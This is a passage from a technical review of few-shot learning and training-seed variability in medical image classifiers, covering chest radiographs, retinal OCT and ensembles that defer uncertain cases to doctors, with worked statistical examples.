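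The researchers' own method, SS-Text+, lost only 0.4 points on the radiographs, from 44.4% to 44.0%. It represents each class by combining its written description with its labelled images, and gives the images more weight when there are more of them. A class with no images is represented by its description alone. When Kang and colleagues tested SS-Text+ on balanced draws with BiomedCLIP, it was among the weaker methods, with a worst-four average of 36.3% for one image per class. The two studies differ in model, datasets and draws, so a method's rank in one is a poor guide to its rank in the other. In each study, the researchers' own method ranked first or close to first overall.

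*Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses unbalanced draws, averaging one to 16 images per class, with fixed settings and no validation set. The main protocols compare as follows.

| Study | Draws per dataset and size | Class mix | How settings were chosen | Variation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woerner and Baumgartner | 100 | balanced | on separate few-shot tasks | none |
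| Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues | 20 | balanced, relaxed and realistic | fixed in advance | none |
| Luo and colleagues | 600 per dataset, mixed sizes | unbalanced | grid centred using another dataset | confidence interval of the mean |
| Kang and colleagues | 20, with three seeds each | balanced | fixed in advance | standard deviation and worst-four average |

None of the four both draws medical images realistically and reports the worst cases. The worst-four averages for radiographs and OCT are probably too favourable, because they come from balanced draws, which always include every disease. A realistic draw can miss a disease entirely, and such a draw is likely to be among the worst.

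### What the pre-trained model already knows

When a classifier does well after seeing five labelled images, most of its ability comes from pre-training. Nechaev and colleagues estimated how many positive cases each of four models needs for an AUC of 0.90. They froze the models, trained a final layer on up to 50 positive cases and fitted a curve:

AUC(n) = α − β / n^γ

Here n is the number of positive cases, α is the ceiling, and β and γ determine how far below it the curve starts and how fast it rises. For pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), the estimate was 2,545 cases for a ResNet-50 pre-trained on everyday photographs. It was 104 for RadDINO, pre-trained on medical images alone, and 24 and 8 for XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP, pre-trained on radiographs paired with text. For a broken collarbone, the estimate was more than 100,000 for all four models.

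The very large estimates mean only that the curve flattens near or below 0.90. The small estimates can also be wrong. The curve for XraySigLIP predicted that 67 cases of collapsed lung tissue would give an AUC of 0.90, but the measured AUC with all available cases was 0.81.

Part of the advantage may also come from overlap between the pre-training data and the test images. All the radiographs came from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. Their structured labels were extracted from the radiologists' reports, so a model that had already matched the same radiographs to their reports would have learned much of the same information. Nechaev and colleagues consider the comparison fair because none of the models had trained on the structured labels, but they do not state that the test radiographs were absent from pre-training. XraySigLIP needed fewer cases than RadDINO for 18 of the 20 findings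 with results for both models, which could reflect the value of learning from text, such overlap or both.

Overlap is hard to rule out for the general models as well. Woerner and Baumgartner note that nobody outside OpenAI can trace what was in the original CLIP training data, which probably included some medical images. They suggest that BiomedCLIP does best on the kinds of image that are common in medical articles. This would be a legitimate advantage for a hospital with similar images, unless the articles included the test images themselves.

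A very large pre-trained model matters less when there are plenty of labels. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared 13 model configurations on an eight-class OCT task, and all had an AUC above 0.985. Starting from ImageNet weights still helped, but RETFound, a retinal foundation model with 303 million weights, was no more accurate than the best models with 23 to 29 million.

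Testing on a different collection from the one used for pre-training gives a cleaner measure of few-label performance. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested a chest radiograph model pre-trained on MIMIC on images from other collections. With four labelled images per class, in realistic draws, the best method raised the model's balanced accuracy from 31.8% to 44.0%.

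## Few-shot tasks built from four chest radiograph databases

Most few-shot experiments give each image a single class, but one chest radiograph can show an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and pneumonia at once. Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda (2025), in *MetaChest*, built a few-shot test for such images from 479,215 radiographs and ran 10,000 small tasks for every setting. In most settings, ordinary transfer learning beat a method designed for few-shot learning. With at least 30 labelled images of each of five new diseases, transfer learning had a mean AUC of 0.731, with a 95% interval of ±0.0005. The AUCs of individual tasks varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 0.026.

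### Known diseases and new ones

The radiographs come from hospitals in California (CheXpert), Massachusetts (MIMIC) and Spain (PadChest), and from the US National Institutes of Health (ChestX-ray14). About two thirds of the images show at least one of 15 findings. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' written reports.

Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda divided the diseases as well as the images. They treated seven findings, such as effusion (fluid around the lungs) and nodules, as known diseases and trained the networks on all the images of them in the databases. They used three more to help decide when to stop that training. The remaining five are the new diseases: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), oedema, pneumothorax (air around the lung), consolidation and pneumonia. None of these five is rare in MetaChest, which has 21,594 labels for pneumonia and 66,386 for cardiomegaly,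 so the scarcity is simulated.

Only CheXpert and MIMIC supply the label "lung opacity", and only the other two databases supply "nodule" and "mass". No image in MetaChest therefore has both an opacity label and a nodule label, although a nodule is a kind of opacity. A network could partly separate these findings by recognising which database an image came from, which would inflate the AUC for known diseases. The five new diseases avoid this problem because all four databases label them.

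### Drawing images that show several diseases

An episode is a small artificial task with its own training draw and its own test images. If every image had one class, a program could simply pick K images per class. With several findings per image, picking five images of pneumonia may also bring in three of oedema. Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda handle this as follows:

1. Choose the known and new diseases for the episode, and sort each group from rarest to most common.
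2. Discard every image that shows a disease outside the chosen ones.
3. Go through the diseases in order, count how many images in the draw already show each one, and add only as many as are missing.
4. Add one normal image, so that every disease has at least one negative example.
5. Build the test set in the same way from images not yet used.

Suppose an episode needs five images each of pneumonia, consolidation and oedema. The program first draws five pneumonia images. If two of them also show consolidation, it adds three more consolidation images. If four of those eight show oedema, it adds one more oedema image. With the normal image, the draw has 10 images instead of 16. K is therefore the minimum number of images per disease, and some diseases will have more.

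The mix of patients in these episodes differs from that in a clinic. The episodes contain almost no healthy people, so the AUC mostly measures how well a classifier tells diseases apart, rather than how well it tells sick people from healthy ones. They also exclude patients who have a chosen disease together with one that was not chosen.

### Classifying by distance to an average

The few-shot method in the comparison comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. A network turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x). The average of these lists over the K labelled images of a class is the class's prototype:

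c(k) = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_K)] / K

The probability that a new image belongs to class k depends on its squared distance d to each prototype:

p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), c(k))) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), c(j)))

In an invented example with two numbers per image, three pneumonia images lie at (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4), and three normal ones at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1). The pneumonia prototype is (3, 2) and the normal one is (0, 0). A new image at (2, 1) has a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 to the pneumonia prototype and 4 + 1 = 5 to the normal one. Its probability of pneumonia is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁵), or 95%.

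Suppose the developer had happened to label a pneumonia image at (3, 7) instead of the one at (3, 4). The pneumonia prototype would move to (3, 3), both squared distances would be 5, and the probability would drop to 50%. With 30 pneumonia images averaging (3, 2), the same replacement would move the prototype by only 0.1 and leave the probability at 94%.

These probabilities add up to 100%, which is wrong for a patient who has two diseases. Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda therefore score each disease separately. They take the average distance from the disease's prototype to all training images in the episode, subtract the new image's distance, and convert the result to a probability with the logistic function. In the first version of the example, the average distance to the pneumonia prototype is 2.64 and the new image's distance is 1.41. The difference of 1.22 gives a probability of 77%.

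Prototypes have another weakness when diseases occur together. If most of the labelled pneumonia images also show effusion, their average represents a mixture of the two. *Purification and Regulation* (Lin, Kuo and Chen, 2026) trains its network to give more weight to images with fewer diseases. On three new diseases from CheXpert, with five labelled images per disease, this method reached a macro-F1 of 0.498, against 0.461 for the next best method. Both figures are means over 1,000 test episodes, reported without a confidence interval or measure of spread.

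The gain is also less useful than it looks. The method found 87% of the cases, but only 36% of its positive predictions were correct. If every test image shows at least one of the three diseases, as the sampling suggests, a classifier that marked every image positive for every disease would have an F1 score of about 0.50.

### Transfer learning against prototypes

For transfer learning, Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda started from ImageNet weights and trained the whole network on the seven known diseases in ordinary batches. In each episode they froze this network, replaced its final layer and trained the new layer for 100 steps on the episode's labelled images. They also trained the prototype network on the known diseases, but in episodes. Both methods therefore used several hundred thousand labels before they were applied to a new disease.

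The table shows the episodes with all five new diseases and no known ones. The spread is calculated from the published interval, as explained below.

| Images per disease, at least | Transfer learning, mean AUC | Spread across episodes | Prototypes, mean AUC | Spread across episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 ± 0.0009 | 0.046 | 0.593 ± 0.0007 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.657 ± 0.0007 | 0.036 | 0.626 ± 0.0005 | 0.026 |
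| 15 | 0.704 ± 0.0005 | 0.026 | 0.635 ± 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 0.731 ± 0.0005 | 0.026 | 0.639 ± 0.0004 | 0.020 |

Prototypes were slightly better with one image per disease, but they hardly improved beyond five images. A likely reason is that more images only make the average more precise, while a trained final layer can also learn which features matter for the new disease.

Prototypes did best when an episode had only one new disease and very few images. With four known diseases, one new one and at least one image of each, their harmonic mean of the AUCs for known and new diseases was 0.736, against 0.714 for transfer learning. With 30 images, transfer learning did better, scoring 0.853 against 0.812.

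The researchers calculate AUC in an unusual way, by pooling the scores for all the diseases in a group. A pneumonia score for one patient is therefore also ranked against an oedema score for another. The results are not directly comparable with AUCs that other studies calculate for each disease and then average.

### What an average over 10,000 episodes measures

Few-shot researchers usually calculate the 95% interval from the standard error across episodes, according to Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*. For transfer learning with 30 images of each new disease, the same calculation as for the satellite images of Luo and colleagues gives

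standard deviation = 0.0005 × √10,000 / 1.96 = 0.026

A million episodes would narrow the interval to ±0.00005, but the possible results for a hospital that labels one set of images and trains once would still have a spread of about 0.026.

Part of the spread comes from the small test sets. Suppose a test set has 115 images, each labelled for five diseases, giving 575 yes-or-no answers, 160 of them "yes". The Hanley–McNeil formula then gives a standard error of about 0.025 at an AUC of 0.73, which would account for nearly all the spread with 30 training images per disease. At the AUC for one image per disease, the standard error is 0.027, which would account for only about a third of the variance. The calculation is rough because answers about the same patient are not independent, but it suggests that the choice of training images mattered a great deal with one image per disease and fairly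 little with 30.

Pooling five diseases also hides variation. In episodes with four known diseases and one new one, the mean AUC for the new disease rose from 0.687 with one image to 0.854 with 30, and the spread fell from 0.17 to 0.066. Some of this spread reflects which of the five new diseases the program picked. In episodes with two known diseases and one new one, the spread was still 0.16 with 30 images, around a mean of 0.821. A shortage of negative test images may explain this, because the procedure guarantees only one. With 30 positive images and one negative, the Hanley–McNeil formula also gives 0.16.

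The published interval is too narrow for most purposes, even as a measure of uncertainty in the average. Lafargue and colleagues point out that episodes reuse the same images, so the interval covers the variation from drawing new episodes from the same collection, but not from collecting images of new patients. On a set of 840 texture photographs, one method's interval was ±0.5 percentage points with the usual 600 overlapping episodes and ±4.5 points when no image appeared twice.

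MetaChest is much larger, but 10,000 episodes still have to reuse its images. Each episode in the last row of the table needs at least 60 pneumonia images, 30 for training and 30 for testing. The 21,594 available are enough for 359 episodes without reuse, so each image appears in about 28 episodes on average. If the spread between episodes stayed the same, 359 episodes with no shared images would give an interval of ±0.0026, five times as wide as the published one.

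The interval also leaves out differences between hospitals. CheXpert and MIMIC supply 86% of the labels for the new diseases, so the average mostly describes two American hospitals. Each training draw mixes images from several databases, but a clinic's own images usually come from one place.

### Resolution and architecture

The researchers also tested larger images and other networks, in episodes with two known diseases, one new one and at least 30 images of each. For MobileNetV3-Small, which has only a million weights, enlarging the images from 224 to 768 pixels square raised the harmonic mean from 0.819 to 0.835. At 1,024 pixels it fell to 0.832. ConvNeXt-Tiny, with 28 million weights, gained only 0.004 between 224 and 768 pixels, nearly all of it on the known diseases. Its AUC for the new disease stayed at 0.845. Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda write that all three networks they tested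 improved at 384 pixels, but in their results DenseNet-121 fell slightly, from 0.832 to 0.830.

Across eight architectures at 384 pixels, the harmonic mean ranged from 0.830 for MobileNetV3-Small and DenseNet-121 to 0.852 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. ConvNeXt-Atto reached 0.847 with an eighth as many weights as ConvNeXt-Tiny. Starting from ImageNet weights mattered more than the choice of architecture, raising the harmonic mean for a larger MobileNet from 0.788 to 0.841.

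Small differences in these comparisons may come from the training run rather than the network. MobileNetV3-Small at 384 pixels scored 0.826 in the main experiment and 0.830 in the resolution experiment, which used batches of 32 images instead of 64. The gap, 0.005 before rounding, is twice the published margin of ±0.002. That margin includes variation between episodes for one trained network, but not variation between training runs. Resolution gains of 0.003 or 0.004 are therefore too small to rely on without repeated training.

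### Rare retinal diseases and artificial scans

MetaChest simulates scarcity, but for some retinal diseases researchers have only a few images. *Improvement Strategies for Few-Shot Learning in OCT Image Classification* (Tai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2021 study in which Yoo, Choi and Kim added five rare diseases to the four classes of the Kermany OCT images. They found the rare scans through Google searches and had 97 for training and 22 for testing, alongside about 84,000 training images and 1,000 test images of the common classes.

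To make up for the shortage, they used CycleGAN, a generative network that learns to translate one kind of image into another without matched pairs. They turned the few real scans of each disease into 2,000 by rotating, shifting and distorting them. They then trained CycleGAN to convert normal scans into diseased ones. After ophthalmologists removed images with severe flaws, each disease had 3,000 generated scans and 2,000 altered real ones. The researchers used these to train the final layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

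Tai and colleagues later repeated the CycleGAN approach, apparently with the same test images.

| Disease | Real training images | Test images | Correct, Yoo and colleagues | Correct, repeat by Tai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central serous chorioretinopathy | 25 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Macular hole | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Macular telangiectasia | 20 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Stargardt disease | 15 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
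| Retinitis pigmentosa | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 97 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

The network of Yoo and colleagues recognised only 3 of the 22 rare scans without added images, and 12 when the only added images were altered real scans. The improvement to 20 is large, but 20 out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from 71% to 99%. In the repeat, the network recognised four fewer, which could be due to different generated images, different settings or chance in training.

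Yoo and colleagues also tried a prototype network, which recognised the same number of rare scans, 20 of 22, without any generated images. Its overall accuracy was lower, 80.8% against 92.1%, because it made more mistakes on the common classes. Those classes make up 98% of the test set, so overall accuracy barely reflects performance on rare diseases. In the later study, a network trained without added images was 97.2% accurate in cross-validation but missed every test image of four of the five rare diseases.

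The results for the common classes are probably too high, because Yoo and colleagues used version 2 of the Kermany images, which has the same patients in its training and test sets. The scans of rare diseases came from the web and showed typical signs, so they were probably easier to classify than a clinic's cases, and a network might partly recognise them by their source.

Tai and colleagues replaced CycleGAN with a newer generator, balanced the classes and added attention modules, which help a network give more weight to the most informative parts of an image. Their best network recognised all 22 rare scans. However, they compared eight versions on the same test set, and a perfect score on 22 images is compatible with a true recognition rate of 85%.

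Zhao, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Inherited Retinal Diseases in Optical Coherence Tomography Images*, used more data, with 2,317 scans from 189 people. In three tests of about 600 images each, their few-shot model assigned 95.7%, 93.4% and 94.8% of images to the correct one of five classes, compared with 87.2%, 86.6% and 88.6% for a baseline model. They report higher accuracies, between 97.4% and 98.3%, because they count five yes-or-no answers per image, and an image put in the wrong class still gets three of the five right. Their intervals for these accuracies are too narrow because they treat the five answers for each image as independent, and also the scans from each person, who supplied about 12 on average.

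## Fifty retrainings on the same images: stable AUC, changing results for patients

A clinic uses one trained network, so its patients' results depend on that network's scores rather than on an average over runs. Two studies measured how much individual results change when the training images stay the same and only the random choices in training differ. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained a chest radiograph classifier 50 times on 78,468 images. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of image type and network design, using between 546 and 223,414 images. Both studies used far more images than a few-shot study, so they isolate the effect of the random choices and do not measure small-sample variation.

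### One radiograph, fifty scores

Zech and colleagues retrained CheXNet, a network that scores chest radiographs for 14 findings, including pneumonia, in 50 separate runs. They started every run from the same ImageNet weights and fine-tuned on the same ChestX-ray14 images with the same settings. Only the order of the training images differed. They then tested all 50 networks on the same 22,433 radiographs.

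The AUC for pneumonia averaged 0.760 and hardly changed between runs. The second-highest of the 50 values was 0.023 above the second-lowest, a gap the researchers use as an approximate 95% range.

The scores of individual radiographs changed much more. Zech and colleagues converted each score to a percentile rank, the share of all test scores for that finding below it. A radiograph's highest rank in the 50 runs was 43 points above its lowest, on average across all radiographs and findings. One radiograph's pneumonia score was at the 48th percentile in one run and at the 95th in another. If a hospital's radiologists read the top tenth first, this patient would be near the front of the queue with one network and in the middle with the other.

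The 43 points are the gap between the two most extreme of 50 runs, so they exaggerate the change a clinic would see if it replaced one network with another. If the ranks follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 50 runs are about 4.5 standard deviations apart, while two random runs differ by about 1.1, so the typical change would be around 11 points.

Ranks can also change a lot when the scores barely do. Pneumonia is rare in this collection, and its average score was only 1.2%, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.4 percentage points. A radiograph whose score rises from 1.0% to 1.4% may pass thousands of others in the ranking without any change in what a doctor would do. Relative to their size, though, the scores varied widely, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) that averaged 0.543 over all findings. A radiograph's highest score across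 the 50 runs was typically about 12 times its lowest.

### How patients change places

In this invented example, two runs score the same eight patients.

| Patient | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B, diseased | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| C, diseased | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| D, diseased | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| E, healthy | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| F, healthy | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
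| G, healthy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| H, healthy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

Both runs score the diseased patient higher in 14 of the 16 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, so both have an AUC of 0.875. With a threshold of 0.65, the first network flags A, B and E, and the second flags C, D and F. Each flags two of the four diseased patients and one healthy patient, but they flag no patient in common.

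AUC stays the same because it measures how many pairs are in the right order, not which ones. It also leaves out pairs of two diseased or two healthy patients, which make up 12 of the 28 pairs here. When a disease is rare, nearly all pairs consist of two healthy people, and a network can reorder healthy people among themselves without changing its AUC.

In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks ten times on the same hospital records to predict which patients would need a hospital admission within 30 days. For admissions due to diabetes, a single network had an AUC of 0.89, but the rank correlation between runs (Kendall's τ) averaged only 0.59. This means that two runs put about 21% of all patient pairs in opposite order, compared with about 3% for emergency admissions of any kind. The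 lists of highest-risk patients that a care manager might contact also differed between runs, and shorter lists overlapped less.

Results can also change when the order of patients' scores does not. If all of a network's scores are slightly higher in one run than in another but the order is the same, AUC does not change, but more patients exceed a fixed threshold. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* (2026) reports an average coefficient of variation of 3.2% for AUC over five seeds, compared with figures of 5.7% to 20.7% for sensitivity and specificity. The paper cites this as support for using AUC as the main measure when no one has validated a threshold. That is reasonable for comparing networks, but a clinic eventually has to set a threshold, and its patients are then exposed to the larger variation in sensitivity and specificity.

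Results for groups of patients can also change while the overall AUC stays steady. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, trained CheXNet 50 times in the same way as Zech and colleagues. No finding's AUC varied by more than 0.023 between networks, but for one finding the gap in sensitivity between men and women varied by 0.226. This does not prove that some networks were truly less fair, because the groups may have been small. Some findings in the study had little more than 50 test cases for each sex. With 50 of each, detecting the finding in six more men and five fewer women changes the gap by 0.22.

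### What the DeLong interval covers

Zech and colleagues also tested their networks on 792 radiographs, to imitate the smaller sets that radiologists label by hand. The range of the pneumonia AUC across runs widened from 0.023 to 0.054. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each network's AUC by DeLong's method, which estimates uncertainty from the test scores without assuming a shape for their distribution. These intervals were 0.137 wide on average.

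In this comparison, on a test set of this size, the choice of patients made the AUC more uncertain than the seed did. The DeLong interval doesn't include the effect of the seed, because the method treats the network as fixed, as the Hanley–McNeil formula does. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, their standard deviations are about 0.035 for the choice of patients and 0.015 for the seed. Together they would give an interval about 0.15 wide, so leaving out the seed makes little difference here. With a few dozen training images, the uncertainty from training would probably be much larger.

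The 95% intervals contained the average AUC of the 50 networks in 698 of 700 cases (99.7%). A rate above 95% is expected here because the intervals account for variation from using different patients, but the patients were the same for all 50 networks.

The range of AUC across runs depended heavily on the number of diseased patients in the test set. On the full test set, it was 0.067 for hernia, which had 42 cases, and 0.004 for effusion, which had roughly 2,900 judging by the networks' average score. Increasing the test set from 792 to 22,433 radiographs reduced the range for hernia only from 0.082 to 0.067, because the larger set probably contained no additional hernia cases. Much of the apparent difference between runs may therefore come from the particular patients in the test set.

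### How much of the variation is test-set noise

Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that this is generally true of standard training. The main experiment used CIFAR-10, which contains small everyday pictures in ten classes and has 10,000 test images. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times for each of four training lengths, changing only the random seed between runs of the same length.

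After 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. To test whether some networks were truly better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the second. A developer who chose the seed that scored best on one set of images would gain almost no accuracy on new ones.

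Jordan also estimated how much the networks' true accuracy varied, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that classify test image i wrongly, and n the number of test images. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test accuracy is the average of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) divided by n. Any variance beyond that reflects true differences between networks:

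σ²(true) ≈ σ²(test set) − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

Independent errors alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of the observed 0.149. The remaining variance corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 0.033 points.

Jordan states exceptions to the argument. True differences were large after only four passes through the data. Jordan also fine-tuned two language models, BERT-base and BERT-large, 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning, and true differences were large in one of them. The last column of the table is the third column squared, divided by the second column squared.

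| Training | Standard deviation on the test set, points | Estimated true standard deviation, points | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

The other exception is a test set that differs from the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

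Training on a few dozen radiographs probably resembles the unstable cases more than the first row. Jordan tested a smaller training set, but it still contained a fifth of CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues found a 40-point range on COVID-19 radiographs, far too wide to be test-set noise. However, most of that range came from changing the training images, which Jordan never did.

The concern about individual patients remains even where the argument holds. The term for test-set noise would be zero if no image's result changed between runs, so this noise exists only because networks classify some images correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Of two images that Jordan singles out, networks classified one correctly in 36.2% of the 60,000 runs and the other in 60.7%. Two networks can therefore make the same number of errors on future patients but misclassify different people.

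A clinic could avoid some errors by combining several networks instead of using one. When Jordan removed 80% of the training images, single networks were 87.5% accurate on average and a large ensemble of them reached 89.8%, which cut the error rate by almost a fifth without any new data. This weakens a defence that a supporter of Jordan's view could offer, that a clinic has to use some network and no patient is worse off in advance if all the candidates are equally accurate.

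Doctors are inconsistent too. Zech and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists disagreed with a colleague's reading of an abdominal CT scan 30% of the time, and with their own earlier reading 25% of the time. But an installed network normally gives the same image the same score every time, so its dependence on the seed becomes visible only when the developer retrains it or when two hospitals use different runs.

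### Choosing a network by its validation score

Developers who train several networks usually keep the one with the best validation score. How much this helps depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the networks. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten networks scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average. On average, its true advantage is this apparent advantage multiplied by the share of variance that comes from real differences. With the CIFAR-10 figures for 64 passes, the best of ten would appear 0.23 points better than average but would actually be about 0.01 points better. With the BERT-large figures, it would appear 3.4 points better and would actually be about 3.0 points better.

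Lockfisch and colleagues studied this choice with medical images, including the OCT scans of OCTMNIST and chest radiographs from CheXpert. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, replaced the final layer with a randomly initialised one and fine-tuned the whole network. Before fine-tuning, the 50 networks of each combination differed only in the weights of that final layer.

On OCT, validation accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points across the 50 networks, depending on the design, while test accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points. Networks with the best validation scores often did worse than others on the test set. The network for which the researchers had chosen the learning rate also did not perform especially well.

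The difference arises partly because validation used 10,832 images and testing used 1,000. The networks also made many more errors on the test images, about 12% on average compared with roughly 2% in validation, which leaves more room for results to change. But these reasons may not explain all of the difference. EfficientNetB0, one of the designs the researchers tried, averaged 86.7% on the test set with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.133 × 0.867 / 1000), or 1.1 points, and it would usually be smaller. Some of these networks were probably better than others at classifying new patients, although errors that cluster in patients with several test images could also explain part of the excess.

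Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that nearly all the networks were statistically indistinguishable. They counted two networks as different only if their confidence intervals did not overlap, and by this criterion only two of the 1,000 networks were worse than the best in their group. They acknowledge that the criterion is conservative. For the ConvNeXt design on OCT, a network had to have a test error rate of 9.9% to count as worse than one with a rate of 6.4%.

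They also used McNemar's test, which compares two networks image by image and can detect smaller differences. On the OCT test set, between 37% and 59% of the networks differed significantly from the first one trained, depending on the design, compared with about 5% expected if all were equally accurate. On the validation set, no more than 16% differed. So the OCT networks did seem to differ in quality on new patients, but this was mostly not visible in the validation scores.

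The way the images were split may be the cause. OCTMNIST's validation images probably share patients with the training set. If so, choosing a network by its validation score favours good performance on patients seen in training rather than on new patients. This would fit Jordan's finding that true differences between runs grow when the test images differ from the training images.

Choosing the run with the best test score does not solve the problem, because that score is then too high an estimate of performance. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a network that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Over five seeds, its AUC ranged from 0.916 to 0.961, with a mean of 0.934. The main results table shows the 0.961 run, although the text notes that it was the highest of the five and recommends the mean as the measure of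 expected performance. For five runs with that mean and spread, the highest AUC would average about 0.956 by chance alone.

A clinic with 40 labelled images would gain more from choosing well among its training runs than a developer with thousands of images would, because the clinic's runs probably differ more in true quality. But the clinic has hardly any images to spare for validation.

### Conflicting results for the same image

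Lockfisch and colleagues also counted how often networks trained the same way assigned different classes to the same image. The rate depended greatly on the task and on how many networks they compared. For breast ultrasound with ResNet50, 48% of the images did not get the same class from all 50 networks. For blood cells with ConvNeXt, the figure was 1.8%. An image counts as a conflict even if only one of the 50 networks gives it a different class, so comparing two random networks is closer to what happens when a developer retrains once.

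| Images | Training images | Two random networks disagree | Any of 50 networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound, ResNet50 | 546 | about 10% | 48% |
| Retinal OCT, four designs | 97,477 | 4% to 6% | shown only in a graph |
| Chest radiographs, four designs | 223,414 | 3% to 4% | shown only in a graph |
| Blood cells, ConvNeXt | 11,959 | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Breast ultrasound had the fewest training images and the most conflict. Blood cells had the least conflict, despite having far fewer training images than OCT or chest radiographs. The breast ultrasound result suggests that the seed matters more with less data, but the table isn't enough to prove this because the tasks also differ in difficulty.

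Conflict is more common where networks make more errors. Lockfisch and colleagues compared EfficientNetB0 with EfficientNetB4, which has almost four times as many weights. On OCT, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 runs agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest radiographs, it was no more accurate and agreement hardly changed. Even on OCT, runs of the larger network conflicted on some patients' images where runs of the smaller one had agreed. In total, 14.3% of OCT images changed from agreement to conflict or the reverse.

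Networks that agree can still be wrong. On chest radiographs, they answered about 17% of the yes-or-no questions about findings incorrectly, but two networks disagreed on only 3% to 4% of them. When two networks disagree, exactly one is wrong, so on average each is wrong in half of the disagreements. Disagreements therefore account for at most 2 of the 17 percentage points of error. About nine-tenths of one network's errors were also errors of the other, so retraining with a new seed would not reveal them.

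### Averaging scores and deferring to a doctor

A developer can reduce the effect of the seed by training several networks and averaging their scores. Zech and colleagues divided their 50 networks into five groups of ten and averaged the scores within each group, which reduced the coefficient of variation from 0.543 to 0.169. If the variation between runs is independent, averaging ten networks should divide the coefficient by the square root of ten, giving 0.172, which is close to the observed value. By the same rule, reducing it to 0.05 would take nearly 120 networks.

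Averaging can also improve the AUC. In the invented example with eight patients, each run puts two pairs in the wrong order, but the averaged scores put all 16 pairs in the right order. This happens because the two runs get different pairs wrong, and averaging would not improve the AUC if they got the same ones wrong. For the emergency admissions studied by Lopez-Martinez and colleagues, averaging reduced the share of patient pairs in opposite order from about 3% to 1%.

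An ensemble can also abstain, deferring a case to a doctor when its members disagree. Jordan found that among images that 30% to 40% of the networks call a cat, about 30% to 40% are cats. The share of votes therefore works as a rough probability, which suggests why disagreement is a useful warning.

Lockfisch and colleagues deferred any image on which the networks in an ensemble disagreed. For breast ultrasound with ResNet50, single networks were between 74.4% and 92.2% accurate. Ensembles of two networks deferred 10.9% of the images and were 88.1% accurate on the rest. Ensembles of six deferred 24.7% and were 92.4% accurate on the rest, about the same as the best single network. For blood cells with ConvNeXt, ensembles of two deferred 0.4% and were 99.4% accurate on the rest.

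An abstaining ensemble skips the hardest images, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with that of a single network. Of 100 patients' ultrasound images, an average ResNet50 network would classify about 84 correctly and 16 wrongly. An ensemble of six would classify about 70 correctly and 6 wrongly, and leave 25 to a doctor (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Whether the ensemble is worthwhile depends on how accurately the doctor classifies those 25 images and how long that takes.

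Even with abstention, a patient's result depends partly on chance. Suppose that 90% of all possible runs would call a certain patient diseased. An ensemble of five runs is unanimous for disease with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so another ensemble trained in the same way could easily defer this patient instead. Two ensembles are very unlikely to give opposite answers, because all five runs in one of them would have to call the patient not diseased, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The seeds can still change whether the patient gets an automatic answer or a doctor's opinion, but that is usually less harmful than changing the diagnosis.

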